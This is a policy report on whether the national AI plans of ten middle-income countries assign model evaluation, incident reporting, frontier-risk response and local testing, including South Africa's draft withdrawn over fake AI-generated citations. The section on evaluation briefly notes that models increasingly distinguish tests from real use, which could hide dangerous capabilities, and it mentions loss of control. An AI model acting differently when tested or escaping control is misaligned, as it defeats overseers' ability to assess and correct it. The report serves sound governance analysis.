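# What middle-income countries' national AI plans say and omit about safety and evaluation

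## The countries, the plans and the four safety functions

A national AI plan is an official document in which a government sets the country's direction on artificial intelligence (AI). It may be called a strategy, a policy, a roadmap or a set of guidelines, and some governments also pass laws to go with it. The plans tend to cover growth, skills and research, along with ethical principles such as fairness and transparency. Safety also requires people to test an AI model before a public service depends on it, receive reports when a system fails, and take charge if a very capable model causes severe harm. This report examines whether governments have settled who does each of these jobs, and how firmly, in ten middle-income countries: Brazil and Mexico in Latin America; Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Viet Nam in Asia.

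### Income groups and the choice of countries

"Middle-income" is a World Bank term. Each 1 July, the Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per person, which is everything a country's residents earn in a year, at home and abroad, divided by the population. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), the Bank converts incomes to US dollars with a formula that smooths short-term swings in exchange rates, and adjusts the thresholds each year for inflation. The current groups cover 218 economies and apply until the end of June 2027. The groups help determine which countries can borrow on easier terms than the market offers. The dollar thresholds below come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026).

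| Income group | GNI per person in 2025 | Core countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | none |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Egypt, India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa, Viet Nam |
| High | more than $14,375 | none |

Of the ten countries, only Viet Nam changed income group on the World Bank's list in July 2026, after its exports grew by more than 15% in both 2024 and 2025. Studies from before that date put it in the lower-middle group.

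An income group is a rough guide to what a state can do about AI. Jordan also moved up in July 2026, largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy was nearly 10% larger. Togo left the low-income group because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%. Neither revision changed what the government could do about AI. The middle-income range is also wide, with income per person at the top of the upper-middle group about twelve times that at the bottom of the lower-middle group. Income per person also doesn't reflect population size, so India can draw on far more engineers than Malaysia, although Malaysians are richer. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and found that income correlates with readiness to govern advanced AI but does not fully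 explain it.

The comparison excludes the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China because of their position in relation to the leading models, not their income. The World Bank classifies China as an upper-middle-income country. Companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, which has included obligations for general-purpose models since August 2025 and applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU market. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list Chinese rules on generative AI services, the labelling of generated content and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help). In the United States, a federal centre works on standards for agents, and a public institute in the United Kingdom has published research on more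 than 30 leading systems.

A government can call in and question AI developers if they are based in its country or cannot do without its market. The ten core countries are mostly customers for the leading models, so their plans have a different problem to solve, and a rule copied from the EU or the US may not solve it.

### Four safety functions

Model evaluation means testing what an AI model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work. Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions from pregnant women. Before the ministry signs the contract, a team asks the model two thousand questions in the patients' languages, and midwives mark the answers. A few testers then spend a week trying to get the chatbot to give dangerous advice. This is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The ministry uses the results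 to decide whether to adopt the chatbot, ask for changes or reject it.

Policy documents often treat evaluation and audit as the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, distinguishes them. Evaluators examine how a model performs, where it is vulnerable and what effects it might have, while auditors check whether an organisation or a system complies with standards, policies or procedures. A company can therefore pass an audit and still sell a chatbot that gives bad advice. Evaluators can test the model alone or the whole system, meaning the product that a supplier builds by adding its own instructions, data and filters to the model. The choice matters because the chatbot's fault could lie in the model or in what the supplier added.

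*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises what public testing bodies from ten jurisdictions regard as good practice. Testers should fix their objective before they start, because it determines whether they should measure the best a model can do or its performance in expected use. A ministry buying a chatbot mainly needs to know about expected use, while the best the model can do matters more when testing for hacking or weapons capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even careful testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

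Incident reporting covers problems that testing missed or that arose in systems no one tested. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm; a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, if a welfare agency's fraud-detection system wrongly stops payments to 4,000 families, the agency reports to the national AI authority within a few days which system it was, what went wrong and how many people lost money. The authority then warns every other agency that bought the same product. If a clerk spots the error the evening before the payments stop, the event is a near miss, and the other buyers would learn just as much from a report on it.

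Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count physical injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights and loss of property among the harms. They credit a country with AI obligations or reporting channels only where these explicitly address AI, so general cybersecurity and data-protection rules do not count. The welfare case supports this strict standard, because a duty to report data breaches would not have caught the error, since nobody stole or leaked anything.

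Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time and the systems built on them. Frontier risk is severe harm from such AI: a large cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Frontier risk covers the most severe cases of malicious use and malfunction. A government can therefore write at length about deepfakes and unemployment without having any arrangement for frontier risk.

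Such an arrangement might be an emergency plan for responding to criminals who use AI agents to break into the power grid's control rooms. The government decides in advance which official takes charge, who may disconnect the affected systems, and whom to call at the developer, which is probably in another country and time zone. Staff rehearse the plan once a year. They would need much the same list of names if the AI system were no longer under its operator's control.

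The evidence for frontier risk is uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe real cyberattacks in which attackers used AI tools. They also report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not understood well enough. But where harm would be widespread and hard to reverse, they still want systems tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way for people to take over or shut the system down.

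Local testing capacity means the people, computing power, data, model access and legal mandate a country needs to test AI systems itself. For example, a team of six at a public university in Nairobi, including a nurse and a linguist, might use rented computing time, a set of test questions in Swahili, and an account that lets them query the model in bulk instead of typing questions by hand. They would also need a letter from the regulator asking for their results, because otherwise nobody would have to read them.

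The reason to have such a team at home is the portability gap, the difference between how safe a model looks where it was tested and how safe it is where people use it. The testing bodies in AISI's summary agree that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system, and that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. Small teams can start modestly. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes advice from France's national institute that evaluators with little money should first decide which decision the test should inform and what result would change it. They can then run light tests and go deeper only where those find something.

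### AI safety institutes

In several countries the government has given much of this work to an AI safety institute, a public body with technical staff that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the idea to the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Until then, companies had normally briefed officials about the risks of their own models. At the summit, the companies present committed to independent testing, and the UK government launched an institute so that it could develop its own ability to test models. By June 2024 the institute had tested five models, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union had set up similar bodies.

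Besides testing, an institute advises ministries on what the results mean for policy. Institutes vary in form and powers. The US government placed its institute inside the national standards agency, while Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre, which lets a government avoid founding a new organisation. The European Union's AI Office can use legal powers under the EU's AI law. The UK institute has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a developer to change a model. Some governments have since renamed their institutes. The British one, referred to above as AISI, is now the AI Security Institute.

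The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the international evaluation network) brings together such bodies from ten jurisdictions to agree on how to test advanced AI. Kenya is the only core country among them. The network started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and AISI reports that the network completed its first guidance on best practice in 2026.

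### Four levels of a provision

A provision is any passage in a plan or a law that bears on one of the four functions. Provisions differ greatly in force, and a reader who only searches a plan for the word "safety" will miss the difference. This section therefore sorts them into four levels: a mention, a commitment with a named body, a legal duty, and a public record that someone did what was promised or required. The table shows an invented but typical sentence at each level.

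| Level | The invented sentence at that level | What a citizen could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "The nation will promote safe and trustworthy AI." | Only that the topic appears |
| Commitment | "By June 2028 the Ministry of Digital Affairs will test AI models for safety before public agencies adopt them." | Whether the ministry set up the tests in time |
| Duty | "No public agency may put an AI model into service until the Ministry of Digital Affairs has tested it and approved it in writing." | Whether the law is in force, and whether an agency broke it |
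| Record | "On 3 May 2029 the Ministry of Digital Affairs refused to approve a health chatbot, which had given dangerous advice in 41 of 1,200 trial conversations." | The test report and the decision |

A mention leaves open who should do what, so nobody can break the promise in it. A commitment tells journalists and members of parliament whom to question, but a minister can still drop the project without breaking any law. Under a duty, an agency that skips the test acts unlawfully. A duty can still go unused for years if the ministry never hires a tester, so the record is a separate level.

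Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make the same distinction in their assessment. For indicators of implementation, they require records of enforcement, incident response or exercises, and do not accept a rule's adoption as proof that anyone carried it out. They also separate laws in force from adopted laws that have not yet taken effect, and from bills still under debate. On the four-level scale, a bill does not yet create a duty, however detailed it is.

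Countries need not reach the levels in order. The UK institute tests models and publishes results without regulatory powers, so a record can exist without a duty. The scale measures how firm a provision is, not how good it is. A legal duty to fill in a two-page form may protect people less than a thorough test that a ministry runs voluntarily. Governments also differ in how much they publish. When Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found no evidence of an arrangement in their listed sources, they entered a "No", but they warn that the arrangement may still exist. A missing record in Egypt or Viet Nam calls for the same caution, although unpublished test results do little to help the next agency that considers buying the same model.

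## How a national AI plan is made and what force it has

Governments make their AI plans in roughly the same order. A ministry commissions the plan, assessors take stock of the country's laws, skills and computing power, and drafters write a text, often with foreign help. The public comments on the draft, and the cabinet approves it. Officials then need a budget and a roadmap that sets out who does what by when. Drafters can easily add a sentence on safety, but finding a body to do the work and money to pay for it is harder.

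### From the commissioning ministry to a draft

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up a drafting committee in July 2025. It told the committee to draw on existing laws, review developments abroad and take in public feedback, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer of the resulting guidelines. In South Africa, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies led the work. This matters for safety because a communications ministry does not run hospitals or police forces, so it depends on other ministries to test what they buy. The department's *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) acknowledges that many departments and public bodies would have to carry out its proposals. Each of them would have to accept the job and find staff for it.

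Before drafting a plan, some governments commission a readiness assessment, a survey of what the country has and lacks. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, has a standard version, which Kenya used. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, reports that Kenya's drafters built on that assessment and added their own analysis of strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges. The challenges they listed included job losses, control over data and weak regulation.

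An assessment can determine what the government builds. Namibia's research commission opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026 and structured it around four gaps that the country's own assessment had found, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*. But safety can suffer if the assessors never ask whether anyone in the country can test a model, because the lack of testers won't appear among the gaps and the drafters will have no finding to address.

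Foreign help ranges from commenting on a finished draft to co-writing the plan. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Gabon's government officials reviewed the draft strategy with development partners, the outside organisations that fund or advise governments. In Panama, two staff members from Georgia Tech, an American university, wrote the ten-year strategy in partnership with the national science secretariat, according to the university (Georgia Tech, 2026). The two, Pascal Van Hentenryck and Timothy M. Brown, held workshops and interviews, and more than 6,700 people answered a national survey. The chipmaker AMD also took part, but Georgia Tech does not specify what the company contributed.

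For a small ministry, outside drafters may be the only way to get a technically competent text within a year. The Global Center on AI Governance worries about whose priorities guide such plans. It points to Zambia, where the Tony Blair Institute gave technical assistance and the government of Finland and a US aid programme also contributed. Outside drafting also creates a practical problem, because a consultant who writes that a ministry will test AI models will be gone when the ministry has to hire the testers.

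Consultation lets people outside government ask for a provision or strengthen one. Kenya's drafters used interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings and online surveys. South Africa published a policy framework in August 2024, received 32 submissions on it, and then allowed 60 days for comments on the full draft. The draft's reference list shows that submissions on the framework came from Microsoft, Huawei, the banking and insurance associations, a university centre for child law, and the Information Regulator, which oversees data protection. The Global Center warns, though, that across Africa only a few elite groups know enough about these technologies to take part.

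### Approval, money and the timetable

A cabinet can approve a draft for public comment or adopt a finished policy, and press reports don't always make clear which has happened. South Africa's Cabinet approved its draft on 25 March 2026 for comment only. Even if adopted, the policy would not have bound any company. The law firm Bowmans noted in *South Africa* (2026) that the draft was not binding law but showed where the government was heading. A supplier would break the law by skipping a test only if Parliament had first passed an act requiring it, or a regulator had made such a rule under an existing act. The draft listed new legislation and a licence for high-risk AI only as options.

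In the draft, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed a National AI Safety Institute that would work with similar bodies abroad and write safety guidelines. The two-sentence entry gives no host, opening date, staff size or budget. The department also wanted an ethics board, a national AI commission or office, a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI. It planned to design the institutions and secure money for them in the 2026/27 financial year, so all of them would have competed for funding that had not yet been secured.

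The funding plan further weakened the institute's position. In their conclusion, the drafters required each sector, such as health or energy, to set targets in its own strategy, with a responsible institution and a budget for each target. That could work for a hospital system that buys diagnostic software, but a safety institute serves every sector, so no single sector has an obvious reason to budget for it. On the four-level scale, the proposal was barely more than a mention.

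In its roadmap, the department scheduled the final policy for 2025/26, a year that ended in March 2026, but it did not publish the draft for public comment until 10 April.

India's committee sorted its tasks into short, medium and long term. In the short term, the government is to set up an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy and an expert committee to advise it. A working national database of AI incidents is planned for the medium term, and new laws for emerging risks for the long term. According to the Press Information Bureau's explainer, a subsidised national facility has more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and the target is 100,000. The committee recommended "adequate resources" for the country's AI safety institute, but the explainer gives no amount. Another budget document may give one, but readers cannot use this summary to check progress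 on safety staff as they can for chips.

Kenya's strategy has a similar imbalance. The Global Center on AI Governance praises it for attaching dates to some recommendations, such as setting up AI hubs in special economic zones, but finds that it gives Kenya no specific role in technical safety research or in setting norms for advanced AI.

Drafters can assign safety work to an existing institution instead of waiting for a new one. Zambia's strategy extends the mandate of the national communications authority to cover AI regulation and ethical compliance. Such an authority already has offices and staff, although the staff may know less about language models than about telephone networks. The Global Center asks how governments will enforce AI rules when they have struggled to enforce data protection law.

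### What the documents bind anyone to do

The table covers India, Kenya and South Africa, and not the other seven core countries.

| | India | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | India AI Governance Guidelines | National AI Strategy, 2025–2030 | Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy |
| Date | Presented February 2026 | Launched March 2025 | Published 10 April 2026 |
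| Type | Guidelines from a government committee | Strategy | Draft policy for public comment |
| Legal force | None of its own; relies on existing laws | None of its own | None, even before withdrawal |
| Money | No sum for the safety institute in the government's explainer | Aims to expand public and private investment | Funding to be secured in 2026/27 |
| Status in December 2026 | Published | Published; period runs to 2030 | Withdrawn; redraft not yet out for comment |

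None of the three documents creates a legal duty, but companies in these countries still have legal duties that affect AI. India's committee concluded that current laws could deal with many AI risks, but it called for an urgent review to find gaps, such as uncertainty over who is liable when a developer, a supplier and a user each contributed to the harm. The Press Information Bureau lists the Information Technology Act of 2000, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, and rules for online platforms that the government amended in 2026 to speed up the removal of AI-generated content. The committee also accepted that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable.

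South Africa also has a data protection law, with a section on decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement. The withdrawal of the AI policy did not change this law, so a bank that lets software refuse loans still has to obey that section.

A plan's status can also change quickly. In May 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted Egypt among the few African countries that had adopted a national AI policy. Egypt had by then published the second edition of its strategy. A month earlier, South Africa had seemed about to join that group.

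### South Africa's withdrawn draft

On 26 April 2026 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the withdrawal of the draft, which had been open for comment for sixteen days. The news site News24 had found that several academic works in the draft's reference list did not exist, and Malatsi confirmed this. He said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, quotes him as calling the failure "not a mere technical issue", because it had damaged the credibility of the whole draft.

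ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that as many as six of the 67 references were false, while DLA Piper estimates that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. The two figures are compatible, since many of the 67 entries are consultation submissions, not academic works. The draft passed through the department and the Cabinet without anyone catching the false references, although it called for human oversight of critical AI decisions, especially those involving generative AI. Malatsi told members of parliament that internal checks had missed the error, and admitted a "massive oversight" and a failure to disclose the use of AI in compiling the references, according to The Star's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026).

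The formal steps took longer. The Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal became public on 5 June. According to SAnews's *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), a minister in the Presidency said that reworking the policy would let it set national standards for the ethical use of AI. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the official gazette on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments.

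By then the department had suspended two officials as a precaution. Moonstone reports in *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* that it had also traced where the false references might have entered the process. An unpaid panel of seven outside experts was to review the draft, recommend changes or deletions, and replace the bad citations. The Citizen gives the original timetable: a review in July, drafting through September, a final panel review in October, Cabinet approval by November or December, and public comment in January 2027.

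That timetable did not hold. In September Malatsi promised to put the new draft before the Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027 (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). In late October the drafting team was working towards a 30 November deadline, and the Cabinet was due to receive the text by March, with public comment only afterwards (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). Members of parliament then asked the officials for a briefing, but the officials replied that they had no mandate to give one (TechCentral, 2026, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*).

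Nothing has replaced the withdrawn draft, and the public will probably not see a new text before the spring of 2027. The department does enforce an internal policy on how its own staff use AI. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, calls the country's absence from the map a direct result of the draft's withdrawal. That may overstate the connection, because the text was only a draft and, with comments due until 10 June, the government would have struggled to adopt a final policy by August anyway.

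The withdrawal undid the only step completed toward the proposed safety institute. The proposal could return, since Malatsi has argued that much of the draft's substance had met no serious challenge before the false references came to light. But the panel can recommend deletions, and the proposal is easy to delete because it is only two sentences long and has no budget. Meanwhile, the parliamentary committee has been considering a proposal for a dedicated AI act, which could make testing or reporting a legal duty.

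### The African Union and UNESCO texts as models

Drafters usually work from existing texts. For African governments, the obvious models are two international texts, neither of which is legally binding. UNESCO's member states decided in November 2019 to prepare an international standard on the ethics of AI in the form of a recommendation (UNESCO 2021, preamble). States do not ratify a recommendation as they would a treaty, so each government decides how far to follow it.

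The Executive Council of the African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) at its meeting in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. The OECD's policy database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), lists the implementation period as 2025–2030, the same as for Kenya's strategy. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect the African Union's strategy to guide countries as they write their own rules. DLA Piper considered South Africa's draft to be in line with the union's call for its members to act.

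The two models are related. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) credits UNESCO with technical and financial support, and the final version acknowledges its technical support. UNESCO also designed the readiness assessment that Kenya used. A government may therefore encounter UNESCO's way of dividing up the subject in the assessment, the continental strategy and the recommendation itself. If that scheme gives a topic little coverage, the government has to draw on another source for it.

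One passage in the South African draft uses the same idea as its model, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, but words it differently. Both texts require governance to cover an AI system's whole life. UNESCO's summary of the *Recommendation* ends the list of stages with "end of use, disassembly and termination", while the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote "from design to deployment, maintenance, and decommissioning".

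The lists of principles differ more. UNESCO's begins with proportionality and doing no harm, then safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, sustainability, and privacy and data protection. South Africa's draft has six: fairness; reliability and safety; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; and accountability. Neither proportionality nor sustainability is among them, although the draft addresses harm and the environment elsewhere. The six match, in wording and order, the principles Microsoft has published for its own AI work since 2018. Microsoft's South African company commented on the 2024 framework, but the list is so widely known that it could have come from many places.

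Kenya's drafters seem to have stayed closer to the African Union, at least in their labels. One of their guiding principles is "local-first". DFS Ethiopia Hub's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), a summary of the union's strategy, also lists "Local First" as a principle. Two shared words are weak evidence of copying, but the phrase is unusual enough to suggest that the drafters had read the union's strategy or worked with people who had.

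On risk, the South African department went beyond both models. It proposed sorting AI systems by level of risk, as the European Union's AI law does, and using a risk management framework from the US standards agency. It turned to UNESCO mainly for ethical guidelines and to the African Union for common standards and shared data platforms. It also wanted local standards based on global ones to count as legal and enforceable "even as they change internationally". A policy alone could not have done that, because a foreign standard becomes binding in South Africa only through South African law.

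## What systematic counts of the plans show

The plans of India and Kenya were vaguer about safety work than about chips and technology hubs. Four research teams have looked for such patterns in larger sets of plans and laws, using a fixed list of questions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh scored 24 countries on how ready they are to govern frontier AI, including seven of the ten core countries: Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Viet Nam. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, rated the national plans of 13 African countries and the African Union's strategy, along with 35 speeches and other public statements. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, calculated the share of African countries that showed any activity on AI safety. To study the link between wealth and talk of risk, Gualandri and Kuzior (2024),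 in *AI Integration and Economic Divides*, counted risk-related terms in six countries' strategies. None of the four studies covers Malaysia.

| Study | Countries | What the researchers counted | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh | 24 worldwide | Legal, institutional and technical arrangements | 31 August 2026 |
| Iluobe and Selvan | 13 in Africa, plus the African Union | Emphasis on development and on safety | Mid-2026 |
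| Segun and colleagues | 41 in Africa | Any activity on safety, accuracy or reliability | November 2023 |
| Gualandri and Kuzior | Bangladesh, Egypt, Germany, India, United Arab Emirates, United States | Frequency of risk-related terms | May 2024 at the latest |

### Arrangements in 24 countries

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh used 22 indicators, from national laws to joint emergency exercises, divided into 130 yes-or-no questions. For each judgement, they recorded the publisher, title, date and web address of the evidence. Laws, institutions and standards had to exist by 31 August 2026. Enforcement decisions, exercises and similar actions generally had to fall between 1 January 2024 and that date. They placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. They describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". They did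 not combine the tiers into a national score or ranking.

For six of the indicators, the table gives the number of countries in the top two tiers and the minimum requirement for tier A.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, of 24 | Minimum for tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | 16 | National AI standards, full membership of the international AI standards committee, and a testing scheme, a recent update or a work plan |
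| Risk monitoring | 16 | An official body in charge, an official risk report, and either regular reports or a recent warning |
| Safety research | 11 | A national research body or programme, a published report, and either funding or an official method for assessing risk |
| Cross-border warnings and exercises | 7 | A recent multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either a sharing agreement or a joint notice |
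| Incident reporting | 6 | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of a case |
| Deployment control | 5 | Approval or filing rules, or required safeguards backed by published test records; a way to suspend a system; and an actual suspension or restriction |

The drop from 16 countries to five reflects both what governments have done and how difficult the criteria are to meet. A government can reach tier A on standards without anyone having examined a product, by adopting an international standard word for word, joining the committee and publishing a work plan. For incident reporting and deployment control, there must be public evidence that an authority has dealt with an actual case since 2024. The low counts therefore mean that few countries have a public record in these two areas, though the other 18 or 19 may still have something in place.

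Fewer than 40% of the countries reached the top two tiers for red teaming. A country can get tier A if its universities or companies have published red-team results and tests of whole systems, even if no ministry has ever asked for a test or read one. Such a country has some of the people it needs to test systems locally, but may not have given them a legal mandate.

Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, so the totals give only a minimum for how many of the 11 poorer countries fell short. Eighteen countries missed the top two tiers on incident reporting, so even if all 13 high-income countries were among them, at least five of the poorer ones were too. For deployment control, the minimum is six of 11. The real numbers are probably higher, because the high-income countries did better overall.

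### How a country gets its tier

A hypothetical country opens an online form for AI incidents in January 2026, and its parliament makes reporting compulsory in March. By the end of August, the authority has not published anything about a specific case, and no official has responded to one in public.

The researchers check the tiers from the top down. Tier S requires a channel, a legal duty, a formal arrangement for sharing information and a published case, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database. Tier A requires the channel, the duty and a published case. The country has no published case, so it fails both. It gets tier B, which requires only one of a channel, a duty or an arrangement for sharing information.

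A neighbour with the same online form and no law would also get tier B. So would a third country whose ministry takes voluntary reports and publishes all of them, because tier A requires a legal duty. On the four-level scale used here, the first country would be rated as having a duty, the neighbour a commitment and the third country a record. Judging which of them protects people best requires the individual answers as well as the tier. The missing case in the first country is also ambiguous, because the authority may have ignored its reports or handled them in confidence, or nobody may have sent one in the five months since the law passed.

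The indicator for laws and policies is easier to score well on. A country with only a national AI strategy is in tier D, the lowest. Adding a code of ethics moves it to tier C, but adding more strategies doesn't move it any higher. If the government then submits an AI bill to parliament, the country moves to tier B, because a bill under debate counts as dedicated legislation. If the data protection authority also fines the maker of a chatbot, the country reaches tier A, even though no AI law is in force yet. More than half of the 24 countries are in the top two tiers, but this doesn't mean that more than half have binding AI laws.

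However, the kind of document most governments have produced counts for little under the rule. A country that published both a strategy like Kenya's and guidelines like India's would still need a bill, a binding rule or a law to get beyond tier C.

### Income and the weight of one country

High-income countries were clearly the best prepared. The eight upper-middle-income countries had made progress on institutions and risk monitoring, but were weaker on assigning responsibility for agents, open models and supply chains, and on international coordination. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh put Egypt, Ethiopia and India in a combined lower-middle- and low-income group. That group was about as prepared overall as the upper-middle-income countries, but weaker in technical safety and testing.

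The upper-middle-income group consists of Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Viet Nam. Only China makes any of the world's leading models. The four technical indicators cover safety research, test benchmarks and datasets, red teaming, and deployment control. With eight countries, that makes 32 scores, four of them China's. If China reached tier S or A on all four, it alone would add 12.5 percentage points to the group's result.

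As a hypothetical example, if the other seven countries reached those tiers in only three of their 28 cells, their share would be 11%. Adding China's four cells would raise the group's share to seven of 32, or 22%, making the group look twice as well prepared. A reader interested in Mexico or Indonesia should therefore take China out of the average before drawing conclusions.

India has even more weight in its group, where it fills four of only 12 technical cells. The finding that the two poorer groups are at a similar level therefore depends heavily on India, a very large country with an AI safety institute. Kenya and Nigeria, the other lower-middle-income core countries, are not in the sample, and the authors warn against extending their results to countries they did not assess. They chose the 24 countries partly by how much public information was available, which probably favoured governments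 that publish a lot.

China's results also call for care because most of the writing group works at Chinese institutions. One of these, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has published its own safety benchmark, and one of the indicators rewards countries for producing such benchmarks. This does not show that the scoring was biased, and the group published its rules in enough detail for another team to repeat the work and check the tiers, at least where the underlying documents are public.

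Gualandri and Kuzior compared how often risk-related terms appeared in six national strategies with each country's economic output per person and the share of manufacturing in its economy. Richer countries emphasized risk more, while lower-middle-income countries were more optimistic and wrote mainly about economic benefits. Manufacturing's share correlated only weakly with emphasis on risk. Vota's summary for aid workers, *Why Do LMIC Governments Want Artificial Intelligence Solutions?* (2024), lists the concerns behind the richer countries' risk terms as data security, privacy, lost jobs and worker safety, none of which is a frontier risk.

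Six countries are very few for a correlation, which would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The countries also fall into two clusters, a richer one (Germany, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) and a poorer one (Bangladesh, Egypt and India). Even if income were unrelated to the use of risk terms, the three richer countries would take the top three places by chance one time in 20.

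A count of the word "risk" would include "the risk of falling behind our competitors" as well as the risk of a faulty medical device, unless someone read each sentence and removed the irrelevant ones. A strategy could also mention risk 50 times without naming a body to deal with it. The documents are also old by now, since the study came out in August 2024, before India's committee presented its guidelines.

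The African ratings do not follow income closely either. Iluobe and Selvan rated Nigeria's plan above South Africa's for its attention to safety, although Nigeria is a lower-middle-income country and South Africa is an upper-middle-income one. They put Egypt's plan in the lowest category. Each rating is a single judgement about one text, but the three fit Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that income explains only part of the difference between countries.

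### What the African plans emphasise

Iluobe and Selvan read each document in full and coded it by hand. They chose hand coding because they judged that African governments had made too few statements devoted to AI, in too many forms and languages, for software to sort the texts by topic. They rated each plan on its tone, its emphasis on economic development, how prominently it treated safety and risk, and how much institutional detail it gave. They sorted the statements by whether the speaker mainly promoted AI, stressed its governance, or did some of both.

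All 13 national plans and the African Union's strategy got a "high" for development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco also got a "high", Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the African Union got "medium-high", and South Africa got "medium". The other six countries, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia, got "low", so nearly half of the national plans gave safety little space. Iluobe and Selvan attribute the imbalance between development and safety partly to scarce resources.

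The rating covers ethics, governance and risk management in general, so a "high" does not mean that a country tests its models. Nigeria's plan stood out because it has a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into categories. That is more than a statement of principles, but it counts as at most a commitment on the four-level scale unless a law requires someone to use the framework.

The authors also separated near-term, "proximate" harms from longer-term, "structural" dangers. Proximate harms include disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. Structural dangers include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the erosion of human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. When the plans and statements addressed safety at all, they focused overwhelmingly on proximate harms.

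The line between proximate and structural safety is not always clear. Kenya's strategy names the power of large platforms as a problem, and the paper uses this as an example of attention to proximate safety, though its own definition treats the concentration of power in companies as structural. The structural category also differs from frontier risk, which covers large cyberattacks but not the economic power of platforms. The paper's finding is therefore good reason to expect little about loss of control in these plans, but weaker evidence about whether any government has prepared for a major AI-assisted cyberattack.

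The table shows the ratings for the four core countries in the study, and for Ethiopia.

| Country | Tone of the plan | Safety in the plan | Safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | No statements in the sample |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low |

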